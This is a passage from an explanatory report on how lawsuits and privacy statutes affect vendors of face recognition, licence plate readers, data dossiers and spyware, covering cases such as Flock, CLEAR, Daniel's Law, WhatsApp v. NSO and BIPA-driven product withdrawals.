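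### How much of the cost reaches the vendor

No vendor is a defendant in the Williams, Osorio or Lipps cases. A face search returns a possible match, and a police officer decides whether to arrest. Section 1983 applies to a private company only if it acts with the authority of the state, which is hard to show when the company merely sold or licensed software. A wrongly arrested person could try instead to sue the vendor for negligence or a defective product. The vendor would reply that the officer should have checked the match, particularly if its contract or manual described matches as investigative leads.

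The total cost is also small. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. If twelve people each received what Williams did, the payments would total $3.6 million before legal fees, slightly less than HireVue agreed to pay over its video interviews. There may be many more wrongful arrests that nobody has connected to a face search, but people cannot sue over a search they do not know about.

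Some of this cost can still reach the vendor through procurement, when an agency chooses and buys a product. In an invented example, a city pays $100,000 a year for face searches and has a 5 percent chance each year of a wrongful arrest that costs it $600,000, including legal fees. Its expected liability is $30,000 a year, which brings the product's expected total cost to $130,000 a year. If a rival product would halve the risk, the city should be willing to pay up to $15,000 a year more for it. The original vendor would then have to improve its product or cut its price to compete.

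The city could also ask the vendor for an indemnity. If the vendor promised to cover all such claims, it would bear the expected cost of $30,000 itself and would have a reason to reduce false matches or refuse searches with blurry images. But a vendor would probably agree to cover only errors in its software, and the two sides could then argue over whether the software or the detective caused the arrest.

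These pressures depend on whether the people who choose the product consider the liability. If the city pays settlements from its general budget, a police department may count only the $100,000 subscription as a cost. Cities also usually pay on behalf of officers who lose such cases, so the detective who relies on a match may bear little of the cost.

The policy changes could affect sales more than the damages do, by either reducing or increasing them. A rule like Detroit's makes each search less useful because an officer has to find other evidence before making an arrest, so a department might decide the subscription is no longer worth the money. But the same rule makes a wrongful arrest less likely and gives the city a defence if one happens. A city that had hesitated to buy face recognition for fear of being sued might therefore go ahead.

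## Other laws used against vendors to police and intelligence agencies

BIPA's exemption for government contractors protects a vendor that runs face searches for the Chicago police. Vendors of licence plate readers, personal dossiers and spyware have similar customers, but the main laws that plaintiffs use against them do not exempt a company merely for holding a government contract. These vendors have needed other defences, with mixed results.

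### Licence plate readers in California

An automated licence plate reader photographs passing cars and turns each plate into searchable text. A California law in force since 2016 requires anyone who operates readers or uses their data to keep the data secure and publish a policy on its use. The law applies to companies and public agencies, including police departments.

Under section 1798.90.54 of the California Civil Code, an individual "harmed by a violation" can sue anyone who "knowingly caused the harm". A court may award actual damages of at least $2,500, legal fees, an injunction, and punitive damages if the defendant acted wilfully or recklessly. Unlike BIPA, the section does not set damages per violation. A driver whose car a company recorded 15 times would therefore probably be owed $2,500, though a plaintiff could argue for $2,500 per recording, or $37,500.

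Hardly anyone used California's license plate reader law for its first ten years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Dormant California License Plate Reader Law Is Driving Class Actions*. That changed in February 2026 with *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*. Brendan Bartholomew had parked in a garage that allegedly recorded plates without publishing a policy. The trial judge dismissed his suit because he had not alleged any harm, but a California appeals court revived it. Fisher Phillips' *California Court Finds Harm in Collection and Use of License Plate Information* reads the decision as treating the missing policy as a harm in itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *No Policy, No Problem* reads it more narrowly, as still requiring something beyond a bare violation.

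The California Supreme Court declined to review *Bartholomew* in May. By July, lawyers were recruiting plaintiffs and filing class actions against shopping malls, hotels, office parks and medical centres, as McGuireWoods' *California's Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026) describes.

On July 20, a different California appeals court reached nearly the opposite result in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*. Digital Recognition Network (DRN) photographs license plates and sells access to the records. Guillermo Mata wanted to represent almost all the Californians whose cars it had photographed, according to FindLaw. DRN conceded that it had recorded his plate at least 15 times. Mata testified that his only harm was the violation of his privacy, and the court held that this was not enough.

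Coblentz's *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the State's ALPR Law* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. First, the statute lets people sue only if a violation has harmed them, so the harm must be something other than the violation itself. Second, the legislative history mentioned damages for people harmed by improper use or unlawful disclosure of plate data, and neither example involved non-compliance alone.

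The first reason is somewhat persuasive. "Harmed" is a less helpful word for plaintiffs than BIPA's "aggrieved", which was central to the decision in *Rosenbach*. But the reading in *Mata* leaves little remedy for mass collection, which the ACLU of Northern California argues is the harm the legislature wanted to prevent. That group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the California Supreme Court to review *Mata*. Unless that court resolves the conflict, trial judges in California may follow either decision.

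If a vendor has unlawfully recorded ten million drivers and *Bartholomew* lets all of them sue, the minimum damages are $25 billion. If *Mata* applies and only 50 drivers can show that somebody misused their records, the minimum is $125,000.

### The suits against Flock Safety

Flock Safety sells license plate readers, and the software that connects them, to police departments and businesses. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in one suit against the company describes a national network of tens of thousands of cameras. Several class actions are before Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco. In June 2026 he chose the lawyers who will lead them, an early step that did not decide the merits.

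The plaintiffs allege that Flock shares millions of drivers' information with federal agencies and police in other states without a lawful policy, according to Bursor & Fisher (2026), one of the firms Chhabria appointed. California agencies may share plate data only with other public agencies, and the state's attorney general reads this to mean agencies in California. Flock can reply that its police customers decide who may search their cameras. A court would then have to decide whether Flock "knowingly caused" the sharing by building and running the network.

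These plaintiffs have a better claim than Mata did, because unlawful disclosure is one of the examples in the legislative history the *Mata* court relied on. They may still have trouble suing as a class. If each driver has to show that an outside agency searched for that driver's car, the court may need to examine search records one driver at a time.

Two drivers suing Flock in a California state court have prepared for that problem by adding other claims. The *Javorsky v. Flock Complaint* (2026) also accuses the company of negligence, unfair competition, intrusion on the drivers' private affairs and a breach of the privacy right in the state constitution. None of these claims carries a guaranteed $2,500, so they would be worth less to a lawyer even if they were easier to prove.

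Plaintiffs also sue Flock's private customers. Schrager's *Home Depot sued over license plate reader use in parking lots* describes a complaint alleging that Home Depot has shared feeds or footage from its Flock cameras with the police since at least March 2025. If shops decide that plate readers are not worth the risk of a lawsuit, Flock would lose those sales and the police would lose access to the cameras.

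The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 also provides damages of at least $2,500, but it is hard to use against plate readers. Congress wrote it to stop people from obtaining names, addresses and other personal details from state motor vehicle records. Photographing a plate on a public street doesn't involve those records, so a claim could arise only if somebody later used them to find out who owned the car.

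The Act also permits government agencies, and private companies acting on their behalf, to use the records in carrying out the agencies' functions. This covers federal, state and local agencies, so it protects police vendors more broadly than BIPA's exemption does. A private parking company that looks up drivers to bill them is a more natural defendant than Flock.

### Thomson Reuters and CLEAR

Thomson Reuters sells a database called CLEAR that compiles personal information from public records and other sources. In December 2020, Oakland activists Rasheed Shabazz and Cat Brooks, the founder of a group that campaigns against police violence, sued the company on behalf of Californians whose data was in CLEAR. They alleged that it sold access to police departments and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Gibbs Law Group and Cohen Milstein's *Californians Can File Claims for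 Money Payments* (2024).

California had no law like BIPA for such dossiers, so the plaintiffs relied on general claims. Law360's *Final Judgment Entered For $27.5 Million Thomson Reuters Data-Selling Settlement* (2025) lists unjust enrichment and unfair competition as the two claims the final judgment disposed of. Neither provides a fixed sum per person. California's unfair competition law allows only an injunction and the return of money or property, not damages, and it requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property.

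The company settled for $27.5 million, and Judge Edward Chen approved the deal on February 21, 2025. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Gets Initial OK on $27.5M Privacy Suit Deal* (2024) put the number of Californians affected at 40 million, so the fund came to about 69 cents a person, less per person than even TikTok paid. The settlement was less than 0.5% of Thomson Reuters' 2024 revenue of about $7.3 billion.

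Fewer than 1 percent of the class filed a claim, which disappointed Chen, according to Courthouse News. ClaimDepot's *Payments Issued in CLEAR Privacy $27.5M Settlement* reports that each claimant received $156.09 and the lawyers received $6.875 million, a quarter of the fund. After fees and expenses, the fund had enough for roughly 124,000 payments of $156.09.

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein say in *TR CLEAR Data Privacy Litigation* that the case also changed Thomson Reuters's practices, but the company still sells CLEAR to the police. Without statutory damages to increase its potential liability, Thomson Reuters could treat the settlement as a modest cost of a product it meant to keep.

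### Daniel's Law

New Jersey has a much stronger law against data brokers, Daniel's Law, but it protects only judges, prosecutors, police officers and family members who live with them. The state passed it in November 2020, four months after a lawyer who had found Judge Esther Salas's address online went to her home to kill her and shot dead her son, Daniel Anderl.

A covered person can send a company written notice to stop disclosing a home address or unlisted telephone number, and the company has ten business days to comply. If it does not, the person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, legal fees and an injunction. The person can also seek punitive damages if the company wilfully or recklessly disregarded the law. Since 2023, courts that find a violation have had to award the damages, whereas damages under BIPA are discretionary.

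The notice solves two problems that weaken other privacy laws. Plaintiffs do not have to discover a secret practice, because they can look themselves up and then write to the broker. They also do not have to prove that a stalker used the address, only that the company kept disclosing it after the deadline.

Covered people can also assign their claims, which means transferring the right to sue to somebody else. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that offers them an online service for sending notices, says it has acquired the claims of more than 19,000 users. A broker that ignored a notice from every one of them would owe Atlas at least $19 million. Like a class action, assignment lets Atlas pursue these claims together, but it doesn't require a judge to approve a class. *Comment On The Third Circuit's Request To Answer Certified Questions* (Parikh, 2025), a letter to the state's highest court from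 a lawyer for the plaintiffs, counts over 150 pending suits under the law.

The defendants include Thomson Reuters, the property site Zillow and many people-search companies. They argue that the law violates the First Amendment because it punishes them for publishing true information. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out in its case page *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that the ban applies even when an address is in public records. EPIC, a privacy group that defends the law, emphasises in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp., et al. v. We Inform LLC, et al* the growing number of threats against judges and court officials.

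In 2024 a federal trial judge, Harvey Bartle, upheld the law, but only by interpreting it to require that the company had been negligent. He thought strict liability, under which a company owes damages however careful it was, would probably be unconstitutional. It could also be absurd, for example if a natural disaster made a company miss the deadline. The Third Circuit was unsure whether New Jersey law allowed this interpretation, so it asked the state's Supreme Court.

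The brokers then argued that the law imposed strict liability, because this would help them get it struck down. The police officers and Atlas argued that it required proof of negligence, even though they would have had less to prove under strict liability. The state's attorney general agreed that negligence was required.

On August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the brokers' reading in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*. The legislature had required wilful or reckless conduct for punitive damages but not for the $1,000. The original law had also included a test of whether a reasonable person would expect a disclosure to expose somebody to harm, but the legislature removed it in 2022. The court left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

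First Amendment experts told Law360 that the ruling had probably doomed the law (*NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*). In September the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the suits while it considered the challenge. On October 27 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version of the law. But *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) notes that, unlike other states' laws, that state's law let officials sue without first alerting the company.

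That difference gives New Jersey a reasonable answer to the fairness objection, because a broker still selling an address ten business days after receiving a letter about it is seldom innocent. The answer is weaker for a small company that receives thousands of letters at once and misses a few despite taking care. A reasonable-effort defence would protect such companies without weakening the law much, but after the August ruling only the legislature could add one.

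Even if the law survives, it will hardly affect what brokers sell to the police. Its definition of disclosure includes selling data as well as posting it on public websites. But a broker can comply by removing the people the law covers, including police officers, and keeping everyone else in databases that the officers' departments may use to find people.

### WhatsApp's suit against NSO

The messaging company WhatsApp, owned by Meta, brought the most successful suit against a vendor to intelligence agencies without relying on a privacy statute. The defendant was NSO Group, an Israeli firm that sells governments Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 of the service's users, and WhatsApp sued that year.

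The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) lists WhatsApp's claims against NSO as violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and breach of WhatsApp's terms of service. The federal Act forbids accessing computers without permission. Victims can sue for their losses and an injunction, usually only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, but the Act provides no statutory damages. WhatsApp could count its spending on responding to the attack as a loss. The users whose phones NSO targeted were not plaintiffs and received nothing.

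NSO argued that it shared its government customers' legal immunity, a defence similar in purpose to BIPA's contractor exemption. A trial judge rejected this argument in 2020 and the Ninth Circuit did so in 2021, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigations and intelligence work by American agencies, but this did not help NSO, which worked for foreign governments.

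Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in late 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton considered the punitive award excessive and reduced it to $4 million that October (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). This lowered the punitive award from about 376 times WhatsApp's losses to nine times.

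Including compensation, NSO now owes ten times WhatsApp's losses. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, that would be about right if victims detected one in ten such attacks and WhatsApp's costs were the only harm. Neither is likely, because NSO designs Pegasus to avoid detection and WhatsApp's costs exclude the harm to the people spied on. The reduced award is about $3,200 per targeted user, which seems too little to deter a company whose customers are governments.

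NSO described the injunction, but not the $4 million award, as a threat to its existence. Hamilton permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users. Before the ruling, NSO had told her that such an order could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Later, around the time it confirmed that American investors were buying the company, NSO said the order would also prevent the US government from using its products, CyberScoop reported. NSO had reason to exaggerate because it wanted the order lifted, and it can still look for other ways into a phone.

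NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the damages and the injunction. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which ten other organisations joined, supports WhatsApp in the Ninth Circuit.

WhatsApp has had trouble enforcing the order. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attacks. Its only witness, a Meta security engineer, said he had found 23 accounts with technical traits that Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. On October 16 Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing, and called WhatsApp's decision to withhold details "a calculated risk" (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

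Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry about exposing security information. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That is an overstatement, since WhatsApp won its main case. But an injunction deters less if proving a violation means disclosing information that helps the violator hide later ones.

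### The journalists from El Salvador

People whose phones were infected with Pegasus have done worse in court than WhatsApp. Researchers found Pegasus on the phones of Carlos Dada and 21 colleagues at El Faro, a news organisation in El Salvador that was investigating the government. According to the Knight Institute's *Dada v. NSO Group*, the phones of El Faro's staff were infected 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, and the attacks intensified around the time El Faro published major stories.

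Dada and others sued NSO in California in November 2022. They asked the court to make NSO return and delete the stolen data and identify the customers who had ordered the surveillance. An order to name customers could discourage sales in a way that damages do not, because a government might value the secrecy of its spyware purchases more than NSO values $4 million.

No court has yet considered whether to grant the relief that the Salvadoran journalists seek against NSO Group. A judge dismissed their case as "entirely foreign" in March 2024, according to The Record's *Appeals court revives Salvadoran journalists' lawsuit against NSO Group*. The Ninth Circuit revived it in July 2025 in a 2–1 decision. On September 30, 2026, the trial court dismissed it again, this time for lack of jurisdiction over NSO. The journalists have appealed.

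WhatsApp is an American company and NSO had used its servers, so it had a much clearer connection to a California court than the journalists did. It could also afford seven years of litigation and had engineers who could trace the attack. The journalists had suffered the more serious invasion of privacy, but they lived in El Salvador, the suspected customer was a foreign government and NSO was in Israel.

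### Damages, injunctions and government sales

The table compares the four main legal routes. The sums are the legal minimums where the law sets them, and otherwise the amounts the company paid or owes.

| Law or case | Damages | Harm the plaintiff must prove | Injunction | Effect on government sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California plate reader law | $2,500 | Appeals courts disagree | Available | Unclear while the Flock suits continue |
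| CLEAR | $27.5 million settlement, or 69 cents a person | Lost money or property, for unfair competition | None at trial, though the plaintiffs' lawyers cite changed practices | Sales continue |
| Daniel's Law | $1,000 per violation | None beyond continued disclosure after notice | Available | Slight, since brokers need remove only covered people |
| *WhatsApp v. NSO* | $4.4 million award | Financial loss from the intrusion | Permanent, under appeal | NSO loses one route into phones |

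The size of the statutory sum matters most when a large group can claim it. At $2,500 each, the 40 million people in the CLEAR case would have had claims worth $100 billion. Thomson Reuters would never have paid that much, but it would probably have paid more than 69 cents a person. Daniel's Law provides a smaller sum and has far fewer possible plaintiffs, yet it may put more pressure on an individual broker, because each ignored notice is written proof of a violation.

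None of these laws has forced a vendor to stop selling to governments. Damages alone are unlikely to do so, since a vendor with reliable public contracts can pay a moderate award and raise its prices. As with Clearview, an order that restricts the product threatens more of the business.

Such an order might do the most damage to Flock. Police departments in California buy its cameras partly to get access to other departments' cameras, and departments in other states value access to California's records. If Chhabria barred Flock from sharing California's records across state lines or with federal agencies, its service would be less valuable even if it kept every customer.

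## Whether lawsuits changed what companies sell

Products that companies dropped, restricted or redesigned because of lawsuits are better evidence of deterrence than the sums plaintiffs have won, since a company can pay a large settlement and carry on as before. Companies seldom give lawsuits as the reason for such a change, so researchers usually have to infer the cause from when and where the company made the change and what it kept.

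### Facebook's withdrawal in 2021

On November 2, 2021, Facebook announced that it would stop recognising faces in users' photos and delete more than a billion face templates. More than a third of its daily users had turned the feature on. The announcement came about eight months after a judge gave final approval to the $650 million BIPA settlement, so the lawsuit may well have influenced the decision.

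Facebook did not mention the lawsuit when it announced that it was shutting down its face recognition system. Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators. PBS's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021) mentioned concern about misuse by governments and the police. The market research firm Forrester suggested in *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* that the feature was bringing diminishing returns as users came to distrust the company. Facebook was also under unusual pressure in autumn 2021 because a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked internal documents.

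The settlement covered only people in Illinois, but Facebook ended the feature worldwide, which suggests that BIPA was not the only cause. Facebook had withdrawn the feature from a single region before, switching off face recognition for European users in 2012 after an audit by Ireland's data protection regulator. But after paying $650 million in Illinois, it may have expected lawsuits in other states, and Texas did sue three months after the announcement.

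The uses that Facebook kept fit the lawsuit explanation better. Pesenti wrote that the company would keep working on face recognition for unlocking devices, recovering accounts and verifying identity. In those cases the person in front of the camera is the user, who can agree to a release. Photo tagging required the software to examine every face in a picture, including those of people who had never agreed to it, which makes BIPA liability hard to avoid. But privacy campaigners objected to the same thing, so this evidence doesn't separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the bad publicity. The settlement probably contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can say whether Facebook would have kept the feature without it.

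Meta was using face recognition again in late 2024, according to the technology site TechCity. It tested the technology to catch fraudulent ads that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover accounts, but excluded Illinois and Texas, as well as the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

Meta has also worked on NameTag, a feature that would let wearers of its smart glasses identify people around them. ARY News' *Meta plans facial recognition for smart glasses as early as this year* reports that the company had dropped a similar idea in 2021 for technical and ethical reasons. Carey (2026), in *Meta Reportedly Eyeing Facial Recognition for Smart Glasses*, describes an internal memo from May 2025 that proposed launching "during a dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. The published part of the memo discusses possible opposition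 from campaigners but does not mention plaintiffs' lawyers, although groups such as the ACLU both campaign and represent plaintiffs.

In June 2026 *WIRED* found code for NameTag, a face-recognition feature, in the app that Meta's glasses use. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that the feature did not appear to be switched on and that Meta said it was only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the software was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed it a day after the *WIRED* article but denied any connection between the two.

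Lawsuits came three months later. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a claim that Meta extracted biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop the system. The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, sued over the unreleased software. These suits cannot have caused the removal in June, but fear of such suits might have, since lawyers had sued Clearview within days of a newspaper exposé.

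### Features switched off in Illinois

Restrictions confined to Illinois are better evidence, because weak demand or bad publicity would affect sales in Indiana and Missouri too. The clearest examples are home cameras that learn to recognise regular visitors. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* says the feature does not work on Nest cameras in Illinois because state legislation may affect its use, "so we've disabled it as a precaution". *Familiar Faces*, a help page from Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, says its version is unavailable in Illinois, Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon, "due to specific legislation". Wyze's *Friendly Faces Troubleshooting* describes the company's version as "strictly prohibited" in Illinois and limited in several other places.

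Google also withholds a Google Photos tool that edits pictures on request. The tool relies on grouping pictures by face, according to 9to5Google, a site that covers the company.

| Feature | Illinois | Texas | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest familiar-face detection | Disabled | None listed | No other state listed |
| Ring Familiar Faces | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable in Portland and Quebec |
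| Wyze Friendly Faces | Prohibited | Limited | Limited in seven other states, New York City and Quebec |
| Google Photos editing on request | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable in some other regions |

The companies plainly restricted these features because of state law. It is less clear how much the right to sue matters, as opposed to the duty to get consent. Texas offers a rough test, because its law also requires consent but only the attorney general can enforce it. Nest restricts its feature in Illinois but not in Texas, which suggests private suits made the difference. But in 2018, four years before Texas sued anyone under its law, Google withheld from both states a different feature, which matched users' selfies to faces in paintings. The two laws also differ in other ways, and a company might find it easier to comply in Texas, which accepts consent in any form, than in Illinois,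 which requires a written release.

Meta has come closest to saying that lawsuits made it withdraw a product. In May 2022, three months after Texas sued it, the company switched off some avatars and camera filters in Illinois and Texas. It said the effects did not use face recognition and that it wanted to avoid meritless litigation. Anja Lambrecht, a marketing professor interviewed in Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*, cites this case and Nest's as examples of companies disabling features to avoid lawsuits. If Meta described the effects accurately, it withdrew a lawful product because of the threat of a suit, though this does not show whether users were worse off without it.

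The 2024 amendment limited each person in Illinois to one recovery. If companies had withheld features mainly because each scan could count as a violation, the features should have started to return after that change. Ring still excluded Illinois when it launched Familiar Faces in December 2025, sixteen months after the amendment. Lambrecht had suggested that the change might not be enough to outweigh the risk.

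A hypothetical example shows why. An Illinois household pays $200 a year for a doorbell subscription, and the camera makes templates of 100 visitors who have signed nothing. If Ring settled at $94 a person, the rate Facebook paid, it would owe $9,400 for that doorbell. Its expected liability would exceed a year's revenue from the household if the chance of a suit were above about 2 percent. The amendment hardly changes this figure, because the 100 visitors are all different people.

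Outside Illinois, Ring leaves much of the legal risk to its customers. The feature is off by default, and Ring warns owners on its help page that some laws require explicit consent from visitors. A spokesperson said users were responsible for following those laws, according to Android Authority, a technology site. A right to sue can therefore keep a feature out of one state without changing how the company offers it elsewhere.

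The same may be true of products for shops. Blue Line Technology, which made the face-scanning door lock at the Missouri shop, had about 50 systems in 12 states in 2021, at roughly $10,000 each, according to Claims Journal. In Illinois, $1,000 claims from ten customers would equal the price of a system, but the same shop owner would face no such claims a few miles away in Missouri. A city ban had a more direct effect in Portland, where a shop stopped using its Blue Line system after the council prohibited private face recognition.

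Some of the strongest claims that BIPA deters companies come from people who want to weaken it. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, says the law has led companies to limit what they offer in Illinois or even leave the state, but gives no figures. In a report by the radio station WJBC that used Nest as its example, Jennifer Huddleston of the American Action Forum, another think tank, called the practice "innovation arbitrage". A trade group said the law kept useful technology out of Illinois but gave no specific example, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation*. The documented cases are real, but mostly involve consumer features from a few large companies. Help pages record only what a company restricts, so a list drawn from them leaves out every biometric product still sold in Illinois.

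### Consent screens, local processing and substitutes

Many companies could have kept their products and asked permission. Facebook's settlement required it to turn face recognition off for users who had not chosen it, and to delete the templates of class members who did not consent after a separate notice. The private lawsuit caused this change, although Facebook had already begun asking new users to opt in by 2019. That year's FTC order also required the company to get explicit consent before using face recognition in ways it had not disclosed.

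Companies can disclose more about their data collection without collecting less. TikTok's settlement barred it from collecting biometric data through its app unless it disclosed the practice and followed the law. In June 2021, a few months after agreeing to settle, TikTok changed its American privacy policy to say that it might collect faceprints and voiceprints. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a study of privacy policies, found that Clearview's policy used the word "biometric" only in a section for Illinois residents. Elsewhere it used terms such as "face vector data", which most readers would be less likely to recognise.

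There is even less evidence on ordinary employers. Nobody seems to have measured what share of Illinois employers had a proper release in, say, 2018 and 2024. The recent fall in lawsuits doesn't show that more employers have one, because it has other possible causes.

Companies can also keep the data on the user's device. In 2022 an Illinois appellate court held in *Barnett v. Apple* that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprints and face data that its customers' phones stored to unlock them, because the customers controlled that data. The ruling gives companies a reason to use such designs, but it did not lead Apple to adopt this one. Apple introduced fingerprint unlocking in 2013, two years before the first BIPA suits, and had good security reasons for keeping the data on the phone. The defence may not work for other features, since Apple still faces a class action over face scans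 on iPhones.

A company may restrict only part of a face recognition feature in Illinois, as Google did with Clips, a small camera that recognised faces without sending them to Google's servers. Google told owners in Illinois that the camera could not download and analyse their Google Photos pictures, but could still learn familiar faces in other ways. Ring, by contrast, stores its face profiles in the cloud and does not offer the feature in Illinois at all. Meta's NameTag code kept unrecognised faces on the phone, which fits the interest in on-device recognition that Pesenti expressed in 2021. This design might reduce Meta's liability, but it would not help strangers who did not want the wearer of the glasses to identify them.

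Evidence that employers replaced biometric scanners with cards or codes is mostly circumstantial. Union Pacific scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at its gates until 2021, two years after a driver sued BNSF over a similar system. Fear of lawsuits or the move away from shared scanners during the pandemic could explain the timing.

### The missing comparison between states

No published study appears to compare Illinois with other states on how many companies adopt biometric products, invest in them or obtain consent. The count of federal cases by Fensom and colleagues covers only companies that were sued, so it cannot show how many others changed their plans to avoid a suit.

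Research on other privacy laws shows that a law's effect on companies can be measured and is not obvious in advance. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) covers 294 website publishers before and after the European Union's main privacy law took effect in May 2018. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among publishers subject to the law with the change among a control group that was not. Publishers subject to the law ended up with about four fewer trackers each, a 14.79 percent reduction relative to the control group.

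Comparing places gives weaker evidence. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) measured tracking on popular websites in ten countries, using California to represent the United States, and found the most tracking in Australia and the United States. Both let companies track people until they object. Countries that require consent first generally had less tracking, but they differ from California in many other ways.

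Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied laws that all fifty states adopted between 2003 and 2018. These laws require companies to tell people when their data leaks. Legislators expected the embarrassment and cost of disclosure to deter poor security, but the study compared states over time and found no systematic evidence that breaches had fallen.

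A study of BIPA could begin by comparing employers' use of biometric time clocks in Illinois and Missouri. As an invented example, suppose that between 2018 and 2022 the share of large employers using these clocks fell from 30 to 24 percent in Illinois and rose from 28 to 34 percent in Missouri. Assuming that use in the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel, researchers would estimate that BIPA reduced use in Illinois by 12 percentage points. They would also need to record whether each employer had written releases, because an employer that obtains consent can keep the clock and still comply.

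Missouri alone would not be enough, for several reasons:

- **The private right needs its own comparison.** Missouri has no similar law, so a difference could come from either BIPA's duties or its lawsuits. Comparing Illinois with Texas would help to isolate the lawsuits, especially before 2022.
- **The pandemic came at a bad time.** It began only fourteen months after *Rosenbach* made suits much easier. Illinois banks and public agencies, which BIPA exempts, went through the same pandemic in the same state, so they would make a useful control group.
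- **Companies may change everywhere at once.** If a vendor adds a consent screen to every clock it sells, Illinois and Missouri will look alike even if BIPA was the only reason. The same comparison would find no effect from Facebook's worldwide shutdown.
- **The 2024 amendment may have been a small change in practice.** John Ochoa, a defence lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, said that most cases had already settled per person, and that settlement demands had not changed much since.

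WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* reports that 23 states have passed or expanded laws restricting the mass collection of biometric data, which gives researchers more states to compare. But few of these laws let individuals sue, so Illinois would still be nearly alone among the states that allow such suits, and anything peculiar to Illinois could distort the result.

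### Texas's thirteen quiet years

Texas passed its biometric law in 2009 but brought no suit under it for almost thirteen years. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta in February 2022 over the photo feature that Facebook had just shut down, and sued Google that October. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, but its settlement also resolved claims about location tracking and private browsing, so the amount paid for the biometric claims is unknown.

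Each Texas settlement was larger than nine well-known BIPA settlements combined. Those nine total about $1.04 billion and include Facebook's, TikTok's and the $40 million from the dating apps Bumble and Badoo that Fensom and colleagues mention. But Texas has far more people than Illinois. Meta's payment came to about $45 per Texas resident, and Facebook's BIPA settlement came to about $51 per Illinois resident. By that measure, private plaintiffs did slightly better, and several years earlier. They may also have made the Texas case easier by showing that Facebook would pay.

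Neither Texas settlement took a product off the market. Facebook had already ended photo tagging, and Google said that it would not have to change its products. The suits seem to have had a larger effect on later products. Meta's face recognition tests of late 2024, Google's photo editing tool and Ring's Familiar Faces were all withheld from Texas. The suits did not start this practice, since Google had withheld its selfie feature there in 2018. But two suits seem to have been enough to make it common among the largest companies.

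Enforcement by state attorneys general may have worried small companies much less than large ones. An attorney general with a few privacy lawyers is unlikely to sue a restaurant over its time clock, and the owner can guess this. Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, still called BIPA the "cornerstone of biometric privacy risk" after both Texas settlements, because individuals can sue under it. Public officials do more than the number of lawsuits suggests, however. Claims Journal reported in 2021 that when agencies in Texas and Washington confirm a violation, they often ask the company to reform voluntarily.

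### The Rite Aid order

The FTC's best-known face recognition case concerned Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020 the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of past theft. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow customers, search them or call the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. The agency said false matches were more common in areas with large Black or Asian populations.

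In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed with the FTC not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received the data to do the same. These terms go further than Facebook's voluntary shutdown, which left the company free to keep its recognition software, and the ACLU's settlement with Clearview, which let the company re-create the templates it deleted. The FTC used its general power to stop unfair practices, so it did not need a biometric law and could act against shops in states without one.

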